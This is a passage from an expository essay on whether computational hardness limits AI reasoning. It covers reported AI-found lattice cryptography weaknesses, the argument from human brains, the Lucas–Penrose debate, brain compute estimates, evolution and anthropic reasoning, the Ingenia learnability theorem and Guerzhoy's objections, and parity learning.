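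The Cryptographic Incident Review Group, made up of outside cryptographers, described the scale of the attack as "galactic" and advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* gives reasons to still take the result seriously. If engineers enlarged the keys in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group also expects improved versions of the attack soon, and does not yet know whether any of them could reduce the computation needed to break the real standards.

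An attack from July 2026 did matter at practical sizes. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a flaw in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that also uses lattices. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the flaw cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the standards process the next day. Such a scheme can therefore lose much of its security without changing what theorists believe about P versus NP or one-way functions in general.

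Anthropic says its November results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the three other papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. This difference also matters outside cryptography, because some proofs that no efficient method can learn certain rules from examples assume that problems on unstructured lattices are hard.

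## Human ability as evidence that expert reasoning is feasible

Nobody has to settle P versus NP to know that expert-level reasoning is possible, because people do it. This is the starting point of the *existence argument*:

1. Human experts reason at expert level.
2. They do it with brains, which are physical systems with limited resources.
3. Whatever a brain computes, a computer can compute at a feasible cost.
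4. So no valid hardness result rules out expert-level reasoning by a machine.

Aaronson used a short version of this argument when he remarked that a computer could simulate a brain neuron by neuron. The argument works even if nobody understands how experts think, so it doesn't require an answer to Gowers's question about how people find proofs. If a theorem seems to show that expert reasoning is infeasible, either the theorem is about something else or one of the argument's premises is false.

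### What experts manage, and with what help

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem shows how modest premise 1 is. Wiles had wanted to prove the theorem since he was ten, but he began serious work only in 1986, when Ken Ribet showed that it would follow from a conjecture in Wiles's field. He worked for seven years, announced a proof in 1993, and then learned from a referee's questions that one step failed. He needed another year and help from his former student Richard Taylor to fix it.

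Experts therefore usually reason with paper, a library and colleagues, and rarely with the brain alone. Paper and libraries are physical and limited too, so the argument still holds if "brains" in premise 2 covers the whole arrangement. Matching it takes more computation, though, because the estimate has to include several people and years of work. Experts also choose which problems to work on, so a machine that solves only the problems people give it does only part of an expert's job.

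### The tractable cognition thesis

Cognitive scientists have their own version of premise 2. Marcello Frixione argued in 2001 that theories of the mind should attribute to people only computations they have time for, and van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, developed this idea into a constraint on psychological theories. On this view, a theory is wrong if it describes people as computing a function that no efficient algorithm computes. In a strict version of the thesis, an efficient algorithm must run in polynomial time. A looser version also allows time exponential in a parameter that stays small in practice, like the number of cameras in the museum example.

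Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy illustrates the constraint. It holds that people see that an atom resembles the solar system by finding the best match between two networks of relations, which is an NP-hard problem. Gentner and Arthur Markman concluded that people must simplify the task and risk a worse match. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that this conclusion abandons the theory while appearing to keep it. On some inputs, a person using a shortcut won't find the best match, though the theory predicts that they will.

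Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time shortcut for an NP-hard problem gives wrong answers on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, one could store the right answers to those in a table and use the shortcut for everything else, which would solve the problem in polynomial time. These failures may not matter in practice, because they could all be on inputs too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

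Applied to experts, the thesis implies that if a sceptic's definition makes expert reasoning NP-hard, that is a reason to doubt the definition rather than the feasibility of expert reasoning. Besold and Robere (2013) apply the same constraint to AI research in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*.

The thesis is less secure as a law of psychology. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a review of work on categorisation, language and social reasoning, describes several cases where the polynomial-time version fails and the looser version holds. In one case from social reasoning, the tasks that people find difficult don't match those that complexity theory ranks as harder. But the existence argument rests on a much weaker claim, that particular experts solved particular problems with brains that run on about 20 watts, which is hard to dispute.

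### Fodor's frame problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that people reason well but doubted that any tractable computation could explain it. His argument, in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), uses a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. If a chemist's reaction stops working, the cause might be a new brand of detergent, a change in the city's water or a door that someone now leaves open. Nothing marks these facts as relevant in advance. The quality of an explanation also depends on everything else the chemist believes, for instance on whether it makes those beliefs simpler as a whole. Someone with a million beliefs has about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of them to consider, and 2^1,000,000 subsets.

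A mind could save time if it were made of modules that each use only a little of the information. But a module can't find an explanation that depends on facts it has no access to, so Fodor held that the most intelligent part of thinking can't be modular. He concluded that computational psychology had no account of this kind of thinking.

People don't take everything relevant into account, which makes Fodor's argument much weaker. Chemists, for example, can miss the cause of a problem for weeks. Thinking of the relevant fact often, but not always, may require little more than a good index. A search engine can find a page among billions in under a second because it built its index beforehand. Fodor could answer that looking things up is different from judging the simplicity of a whole body of beliefs, and nobody has a good theory of how people make that judgment. But people evidently do make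 it, so the lack of a theory is a poor reason to think that no feasible process exists.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Premise 3 fails if brains do something that no computer can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem proves that they do, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

Suppose that the statements a mathematician could ever prove are the theorems of some formal system F. If F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a sentence G that in effect means "F does not prove this sentence". Because F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so G is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and so prove G, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning works for every F, so on this view no machine is equivalent to the mathematician.

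Hilary Putnam had published the standard reply in 1960. The mathematician has shown only that *if* F is consistent then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. That knowledge is reasonable to assume for a textbook system with a page of axioms, but much less so if F is a complete description of the mathematician's own abilities, which might run to billions of lines. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that the argument doesn't rule out that mathematicians are machines that can't find out which machine they are.

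Mathematicians may also be inconsistent. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's logical system in 1901, and the system in the first edition of W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* (1940) was also inconsistent. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit inconsistent systems, which can prove every statement. It also doesn't rule out a program that adopts conjectures and withdraws the ones that fail. Penrose replies that mathematicians correct their slips and that their considered methods are sound. His 1994 book gives a second version of the argument, which assumes we know that our own reasoning is sound. David Chalmers answered in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a machine.

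Penrose does not deny that the brain is physical. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose thinks thought may well be computation of some sort, though not the sort a Turing machine can perform. Ordinary quantum effects wouldn't be enough, because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, if slowly. Penrose therefore appeals to undiscovered physics acting in tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that delicate quantum states in the brain would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too short to affect a neuron that takes a thousandth of a second to fire. Penrose's collaborator Stuart Hameroff disputes the figures Tegmark used.

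Others reject premise 3 without appealing to Gödel. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church–Turing thesis* argues that some formalisms can express more than Turing machines can, and that the mind belongs with them. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure. *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* observes that all attempts so far to define such procedures have agreed with one another. It is easy to write down a formalism that can express more than Turing machines can, but it matters here only if the brain, or something else, is found to implement it.

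Very little of a mathematician's work consists of recognising Gödel sentences. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right that a machine lacks this ability, it could still solve the problems that specialists solve.

### How much a brain computes

A simulated brain would also have to run on a feasible amount of computing power. The amount it needs depends on how much detail it must copy. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) lists the computing power needed to simulate one neuron at several levels of detail. The last column multiplies these figures by the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons.

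| What the simulation copies | Operations per second, one neuron | Operations per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |

Most other published estimates fall within this range. In the 1990s Hans Moravec scaled up an estimate for the retina and got about 10¹⁴. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gives an extreme figure of 10⁴³ for a simulation that has to follow individual molecules.

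The supercomputer El Capitan managed about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second when it became the world's fastest in November 2024. That is enough for the first three rows of the table but not the fourth, and it is far short of 10⁴³. To reject premise 3 because it requires too much computation, one would have to believe that proving a theorem depends on what individual molecules do. This seems unlikely, because brains keep working during mild fevers and after cups of coffee, which disturb molecules throughout the brain.

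None of these quantities grows exponentially with the difficulty of the problem. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 100,000 mathematicians working day and night for a century would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Trying every assignment to a formula with 98 variables takes about the same number. So mathematicians don't use exhaustive search on any large scale.

### Finding the program

The existence argument therefore holds up fairly well, but it bounds only the computation needed to run an expert reasoner. Finding one could still be infeasible, just as a decryption program can run quickly but be infeasible to find without the key.

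Evolution did produce minds capable of expert reasoning, but Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, warn against assuming that evolution gets around intractability. They describe a task whose input is a list of situations, the possible actions, and scores for how well each action suits each situation. The task is to find a mind of a given design that scores above some threshold. They prove that this is NP-hard for three designs that psychologists favour: minds built from simple rules of thumb, minds built from specialised modules, and minds that trade accuracy against effort. All three are fast to run. A mind that examines every option and picks the best is easy to evolve, because its program is short, but intractable to run. So making the mind faster to run makes it harder to find.

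Randomness wouldn't let evolution avoid this difficulty, since randomised algorithms are also believed to be unable to solve NP-hard problems efficiently. But the proof covers every possible list of situations, including lists that encode hard puzzles. Rich and colleagues suspect that the real world is somehow "friendly", meaning that the tasks in it tend to be ones that minds can solve.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer using the name Squark, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle more or less any intellectual task, is feasible to run but hard to design. Squark accepts that running such a system is feasible because humans are examples. For the design problem, Squark supposes that some formula scores programs by how well they solve problems of all kinds in limited time. Designing AGI then means finding a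 program with a high score, and Squark conjectures that the work this takes grows exponentially with the program's length.

Evolution had limited resources too, so on this view it should have failed to produce intelligence. Squark's answer is that in an infinite universe evolution succeeds somewhere by luck, and observers exist only in the places where it did. Squark supposes that intelligence has two parts. Natural selection could improve the easy part gradually, but the hard part appeared by chance in an ape-like ancestor and replaced a crude mechanism that did the same job. Engineers would have no hope of inventing the hard part and would have to copy it from the brain.

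The conjecture has little support. Squark likens a machine that solves every problem to an algorithm for NP-complete problems because both sound too good to be true, but gives no reduction from one to the other. In the comments, Squark agreed that human-level AI might still be within practical reach even if the general design problem is exponential. A later note describes the post's treatment of luck as "unforgivably oversimplified". Squark also cited theorem proving as a task that existing AI failed at because it requires creativity, but the AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 have made that example outdated.

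One commenter raised a better objection. Evolution may have needed luck only once, but fertilised eggs repeatedly grow into thinking brains. This narrows the gap in the existence argument. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) between birth and expertise. Learning to be an expert is therefore feasible for something that starts out as a human baby does. The instructions for that starting point fit into a genome of about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes. Finding a suitable starting point without copying the human one may still be infeasible.

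### Whether evolution was lucky

A lock with 1,000 dials of ten digits each can be opened in at most 10,000 moves if every dial clicks at the right digit. If nothing happens until all the dials are right, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to try. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether the evolution of intelligence was more like opening the first lock or the second. In their "Non-hard Intelligence" scenario, small improvements lead all the way from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop intelligence. In "Hard Intelligence", only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of those planets does. People in either scenario would find that evolution had produced their ancestors.

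How much we can learn from our own existence depends on a dispute in probability theory. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers of their kind. Every evolved intelligent being lives where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth is then no evidence that it evolved easily. Under the *self-indication assumption*, observers should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If they initially thought Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence equally likely, they should then consider Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, and no realistic evidence from biology could outweigh that. This would rescue the evolutionary argument, but reaching a conclusion about biology so easily is suspicious. The same assumption also implies that we should be certain there are infinitely many observers like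 us, if we initially gave that any chance.

Even without the second assumption, some facts about evolution are informative. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since independently evolved good memories and the use of tools. Because we exist, we were bound to find these abilities among our own ancestors, but not in other lineages. So the path from a worm's nervous system to a crow's is probably not extraordinarily hard, at least on a planet like Earth. Evolution may still have needed great luck earlier, to produce neurons, or later, to get from crow-level intelligence to human mathematicians. The brains of crows and octopuses may also work in a way that evolution couldn't have extended to human level.

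The timing of human evolution provides a second kind of evidence. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time t is then proportional to tⁿ. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, and without us the planet would have stayed habitable for perhaps another 1.1 billion, so we arrived after about 80% of the available time. Among planets where intelligence evolves, a fraction 0.8ⁿ would have it this early. For seven steps that is 21%, which agrees with a calculation by Robin Hanson. For a hundred steps it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If this model is right, evolution can't have completed hundreds of hard steps by luck.

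However, the formula doesn't depend on how hard each step is, so a single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fits the timing. That step could even be recent, as in Squark's story, because observers appear soon after the last hard step, whenever it happens. Brandon Carter, who introduced this kind of reasoning, thought the timing showed that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. It would be a coincidence if the usual time matched Earth's habitable period, so the usual time is probably far longer.

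Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence moderately supports the evolutionary argument under the self-sampling assumption. This seems about right for the evolutionary steps between worms and crows, but somewhat too strong for the rest.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. They put the number of neurons in all animals alive at any one time at about 10²⁵, a deliberately high estimate. Simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second (though their figures for computation per neuron suggest about 10³⁴ for the lower end). Even the lowest figure is several trillion times what the supercomputer El Capitan can do. Engineers could need far less computation, since much of evolution's work went into things like immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether the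 reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Evolution's success therefore doesn't show that engineers could get enough computing power to do the same thing.

### Guerzhoy's dilemma

Guerzhoy replies to sceptics that Earth is a physical system and it produced organisms that use language at human level. If P ≠ NP would make producing such organisms intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He mentions that a selection effect might explain the unlikely event, but he thinks that anyone who has to choose should sooner doubt P ≠ NP than accept that the event happened, and a minority of theorists already doubt P ≠ NP. Sceptics who believe that the mind is physical and assume P ≠ NP may therefore be begging the question.

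This overlooks a third possibility, that the problem was easy in Earth's case. A worst-case result leaves room for easy instances, and Earth was only one instance. Someone who finds a divisor of a 600-digit number in under a second may have been given an even number, so their success doesn't imply that factoring is easy or that a miracle occurred. Likewise, producing intelligent organisms could be intractable over all possible environments and still be easy in ours.

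To call something "exponentially unlikely," one must also say what quantity the probability shrinks with. A probability can shrink exponentially over a series of increasingly large problems, but Earth is one problem of one size, and exponential search is feasible when the size is small. Eric Baum estimates very roughly that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each had tried one design at random, they could have found, without special luck, a feature that takes about 100 bits to specify. A chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ corresponds to about 3,300 bits, the length of a short paragraph of text. Blind search would not find a feature of that size, but selection could still assemble it if each small part was useful by itself.

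P = NP doesn't explain much either. It would mean that a fast algorithm for designing intelligent organisms exists, if that problem is in NP. But evolution works by mutation and selection, and nothing guarantees that this is the fast algorithm, so the evolution of intelligence on Earth could still be just as improbable.

Guerzhoy's dilemma does work against a sceptic who makes the stronger claim that any physical process with realistic resources would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence on a planet like ours. No NP-hardness proof supports that claim, and anyone who holds it must accept that we owe our existence to enormous luck. That position is consistent if the universe is large enough, and Shulman and Bostrom's evidence only restricts where the luck could have occurred.

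A sceptic can avoid the dilemma by arguing that engineers face a different search from evolution's. Engineers have decades rather than billions of years, but unlike evolution, they have existing experts and those experts' writing to work from. The Ingenia theorem is meant to show that learning to behave as people do is intractable even with such examples.

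## Whether expert reasoning can be learned from data

A fast program for expert reasoning could exist and still be infeasible to find by training on examples of what people do. Theorists have studied such limits since 1984, when Leslie Valiant published *A Theory of the Learnable*. He treated learning as gaining knowledge without explicit programming, asked which concepts a machine can learn in a polynomial number of steps, and thought that computational complexity seriously limited what could be learned. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that learning human-like thinking from data is infeasible. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a coherent part of one.

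### Dr Ingenia's task

In the paper's thought experiment, an engineer named Dr Ingenia tries to produce a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can repeatedly draw examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Situations are strings of up to n bits, so n measures how complicated they can be.

The formal problem, *AI-by-Learning*, gives Ingenia this source of examples and a size limit K. The task is to produce a program of at most K bits that chooses human-like behaviour more often than chance would. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ contains the ones that people might display in situation s, a program A succeeds when

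Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

for a randomly drawn situation s. The margin ε(n) has to be *non-negligible*, which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time either, only with some non-negligible probability.

This standard is very low. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, two of which are human-like in any given situation, so a random choice is human-like 25% of the time. Suppose also that the margin over chance and the probability that training succeeds both only have to reach 1/n, where n is the length of the situation in bits. For situations of 1,000 bits, it is then enough if one training run in a thousand produces a program that behaves acceptably 25.1% of the time.

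The other conditions also favor Ingenia. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias, and Ingenia can freely use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The researchers grant that thinking is a form of computation, so some program does behave like a person. They also let Ingenia consider only programs that run in polynomial time, so the difficulty can't come from running the finished system. Real engineers work under worse conditions, and the researchers argue that if Ingenia's task is intractable, the engineers' task must be too.

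### Telling perfect from chance

The proof is a reduction from a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. An instance consists of a size limit k and a source of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It comes with a guarantee that one of two things is true:

- some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time;
- no program of at most k bits, fast or slow, predicts y noticeably better than a coin flip.

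"Noticeably" means by more than 1/2^(nᶜ), for a constant c between 0 and 1. With c = ½ and n = 10,000, this threshold is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which of the two is true is NP-hard, even though they are so far apart. Roughly speaking, each x in his construction is a locked message and y is its content. Various combinations of many long random keys open the locks. A program of k bits can hold only a few keys, and the hard part is working out whether any small enough set of keys opens every message.

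Now suppose somebody had an efficient learner for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learner on samples, which produces a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples and record how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best score.
5. Answer "perfect" if the best score is clearly above 50%, and "chance" if it isn't.

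If a perfect program exists, the learner beats chance in a non-negligible fraction of its runs. If one run in 100 produces a program with 51% accuracy, the probability that 1,000 runs produce none is about 1 in 23,000. A million fresh samples measure a program's accuracy to within about 0.05 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 51% from 50%. If no program of k bits beats a coin flip, the learner can't produce one, and every score stays near 50%. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so an efficient learner would give an efficient randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, a result known as the Ingenia theorem.

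### Decoys

AI systems already converse, write programs and prove theorems, but van Rooij and colleagues argue that these systems must still behave unlike people in an enormous number of situations. They reason that any system engineers can build comes from a procedure that stops within a reasonable time, and that no such procedure can solve AI-by-Learning. They call such systems *decoys*. In their view, decoys seem human-like because engineers mistake improvement over the previous system for closeness to people, and more rigorous tests then reveal the difference. They cite 2023 research by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that the sudden appearance of new abilities in larger models often results from the choice of metric.

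They also argue that engineers can't get around the theorem by modelling one mental capacity at a time. If modelling each part and joining the parts were both tractable, modelling the whole would be tractable too, which the theorem rules out. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because these also have to cope with an unlimited range of situations.

The researchers' claim that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard is hard to believe. A random string of 1,000 characters has practically no chance of being a valid Lean proof of a given theorem, so a system that proves one theorem in a thousand does far better than chance. Strictly, the theorem is about what happens as n grows, so no finite record of successes can refute it. For the same reason, it can't show that any existing system fails.

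In June 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They now allow that AI systems may match people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and apply the theorem to performance across all domains. They also argue that nobody can automate cognitive science, because constructing theories of the mind is intractable. They accept that this also limits human scientists, who can only propose theories, often badly wrong ones, and slowly analyse them. But if people make progress this way without solving the intractable problem, a machine might too.

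### Which distribution the proof is about

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof doesn't establish what the researchers claim. His article appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem.

His main objection is that D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D is whatever source of pairs the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies, which need not involve people. A learner that works on human behaviour may not work on Hirahara's locked messages, so it can't be relied on in step 2. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes a learner that works "regardless of the distribution".

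The proof shows that for every efficient learner there is some distribution on which it fails, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. This doesn't imply the researchers' main claim, that every efficient learner fails on one particular distribution, human behaviour. The proven result still holds if we consider only distributions that a fast program can generate, and van Rooij has suggested that this restriction is significant. Human behaviour presumably meets it, but so do many sources of strings that no person would produce.

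Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers can do. The mathematics is unchanged if the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels for what they show. The proof would then imply that learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is intractable, but neural networks have classified it well since 2012.

A defender could answer that ImageNet photographs are limited in size, so success with them is no evidence about growth with n. But the situations people face are limited in size too. The answer also fails for Guerzhoy's other example, learning whether an image's average brightness is below or above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which efficient learners can do for images of any size.

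Van Rooij and Guest don't cite Guerzhoy or discuss his objection in their 2026 article, though their concession about well-circumscribed tasks seems to answer the ImageNet example. The concession doesn't fix the proof, because the formal problem contains no condition that separates narrow tasks from general ones.

Children are another counterexample. If thinking is computation, then whatever happens in a growing child's brain is one of the learning methods Ingenia can freely use. So if the theorem applied to human behaviour, children could not learn to behave like people.

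### Ways to repair the proof

Guerzhoy thinks somebody could try to prove a version about real human behaviour, but sees serious barriers. The proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. It would also have to show that human behaviour leaves enough freedom to encode hard problems, even though grammar, the rules of chess and the structure of natural images restrict it.

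A good definition wouldn't be enough, because NP-hardness is a property of infinite families of instances and human behaviour is one distribution. The researchers assume that a human-like program exists, so a "learner" that ignored its data and always printed that program would solve the problem at once. Piotr Berman proved in 1978 that a yes-or-no problem with at most one instance of each size can't be NP-hard unless P = NP. A repaired theorem would therefore have to cover a family of distributions. For instance, it could cover all possible human communities, each with its own language and customs, and show that some of them encode 3-SAT formulas. Real communities probably don't encode such formulas, because children learn the ways of whichever community they grow up in.

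Another way to repair the argument starts from the fact that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one of the 64 rounds of SHA-256, the scrambling function that Bitcoin uses, in just under 17 minutes. So human behaviour can include input-output pairs from which nobody knows how to learn the rule that produced them.

Guerzhoy answers that the examples could include the written working, which may make the rule easy to learn. The training data could also include computer code for the algorithm. Without either, learning may become impossible, but in an uninteresting way. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random pad, and this is not a limit on anyone's intelligence. Anyone who repairs the proof by picking out an unlearnable part of human behaviour has to show that this part matters.

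### From NP-hard to astronomical

Van Rooij and colleagues write that attempts to scale up will "necessarily consume an *astronomical* amount of resources", including time and examples. Even if their theorem were about human behaviour, this claim would not follow from P ≠ NP.

The reduction uses randomness, so it needs the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Like P ≠ NP, that assumption excludes only polynomial running times. The exponential time hypothesis would exclude some longer running times too, but it is unproven, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced a disproof.

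Even the hypothesis would not be enough by itself, because a reduction can make instances much larger. Suppose it turns a 3-SAT formula with m variables into a learning problem whose situations are each n = m¹⁰ bits long. A running time of 2ᵐ steps is then 2^(n^0.1). For situations of ten billion bits, that is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, fewer than it takes to read one situation.

The claim about examples has a different flaw. Guerzhoy suggests that the researchers implicitly treat language models like n-gram models, which would need exponentially many examples. But if each situation has one right answer and some K-bit program always gives it, a number of examples proportional to K is enough to find a good program, given unlimited computing time. For K = 1 billion, about 70 billion random examples would almost certainly eliminate every program of that size that is wrong more than 1% of the time. There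 would be enough data, but searching through the 2^1,000,000,000 candidates might still take astronomically long.

### Older limits on learning

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a neural network with only three nodes is NP-hard. Two of the nodes each draw a flat boundary through the space of inputs, and the third combines their outputs. Suppose this third node fires only when both of the others do. Every positive example must then be on the right side of both boundaries, and every negative example on the wrong side of at least one. If we knew which boundary should exclude each negative example, we could find both boundaries quickly by linear programming. But there are 2ᴺ ways to divide N negative examples between the two boundaries.

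This proof concerns fitting every example exactly, with a network of that particular shape, for any possible training set. Blum and Rivest also described a network that is hard to train but becomes easier to train with a more powerful representation. Engineers today likewise use networks much larger than the task requires.

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant proved a limit on learning that holds whatever kind of program the learner produces. An encryption scheme such as RSA lets anyone encrypt with a public key, so anyone can make training examples by encrypting random messages and pairing each result with one bit of the original. A small circuit that contains the secret key predicts this bit perfectly, but a learner that predicted it even slightly better than chance would break the scheme. Kearns and Valiant concluded that if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm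 can learn all small logical formulas, all shallow neural networks, or all *finite automata*, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states.

The Ingenia theorem resembles this older result in that a fast program exists, the data are perfect, and the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. The newer theorem doesn't assume that any cryptography is secure, but it does require the learner's program to stay within the size limit. A program with enough memory could store every key in Hirahara's construction instead of choosing among them. Hirahara observed that mildly strengthening his theorem, to cover programs somewhat further above the minimum size, would rule out Heuristica, the world in which NP problems are hard only in the worst case. Theorists have tried to rule it out for decades. Applying the Ingenia theorem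 to networks with memory to spare would therefore require either a breakthrough of that kind or a cryptographic assumption.

Whether a learner can identify finite automata efficiently also depends on the information it can get. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can identify any finite automaton in polynomial time if it can ask about strings of its own choosing as well as receive examples. The Ingenia proof covers only learners that receive random examples, because the reduction can't supply any other information. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a system that can question experts, run experiments or submit its proofs to Lean, even though van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia is free to use any means.

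The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, describe a limit on learning that comes from a lack of information. Suppose a learner must answer yes or no for each three-bit input and has seen the right answers for five of the eight inputs. There are 2³ = 8 ways to fill in the other three answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets an average of 1.5 out of three right across these eight possibilities. So if every function is equally likely, no learner does better on average than any other on inputs it hasn't seen.

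For longer inputs, nearly all functions are enormous random tables that no program of feasible size could compute. The Ingenia theorem is stronger in this respect, because a learner can fail even when a short, fast program produces the right answers. Guerzhoy points out that, even under the no-free-lunch theorems, there is a good learner for any particular computable function. That learner succeeds because of its *inductive bias*, its preference for some explanations of the data over others.

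### Parity

Parity is the standard example of a function that is easy to compute but hard for neural networks to learn. Someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of n bits. The output is 1 if the chosen positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the positions can compute the output in a single pass through the string.

Engineers train most neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most improves the predictions. With parity, a nearly correct rule predicts no better than guessing. If the secret positions are 2, 5 and 7, a rule that uses 2, 5 and 8 is wrong whenever bits 7 and 8 differ, which is half the time. Gradient descent therefore has little to guide it until all the positions are right.

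Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. There are 2ⁿ of them, and a network's response to a change in one weight can correlate noticeably with only a few. For a typical secret, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is therefore only about 2^(−n/2). For n = 100 this is roughly 10⁻¹⁵, and detecting it would take around 2¹⁰⁰ random examples. *The subset parity learning problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents the resulting theorem as a game in which one player hides the positions and the other chooses how to train. The chance of reaching even 51% accuracy is exponentially small in n, whether or not P = NP.

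Another method, Gaussian elimination, learns parity easily because each example is a linear equation in "exclusive or" arithmetic. It finds the secret positions from slightly more than n correct examples. If a random tenth of the answers are wrong, however, nobody knows an efficient method. Encryption with unstructured lattices is based on a close relative of this noisy problem.

The difficulty of learning also depends on the number of examples. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 positions matter. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose those 20, and 150 random examples almost always rule out all but one. Finding it from so few examples would take roughly 10²³ steps, even with a clever search. With slightly more than 1,000 examples, Gaussian elimination can find it in about a billion steps. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) studies such gaps, in which efficient learning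 is impossible even with many more examples than are necessary in principle, but a small further increase makes learning much faster. An impossibility result for learning may therefore hold for one amount of data and fail for a slightly larger amount.

Written-out intermediate steps help even more. Suppose each example also shows, after every position, whether the count of 1s in the secret positions so far is odd or even. To tell whether position 7 is secret, the learner only has to check whether this running answer changes when bit 7 is a 1. It now faces n small questions instead of one question with 2ⁿ possible answers. For 100 positions, 20 random examples are nearly always enough. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that networks can learn parity efficiently by gradient descent from examples with such steps, and Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a similar result for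 a small transformer in 2024.

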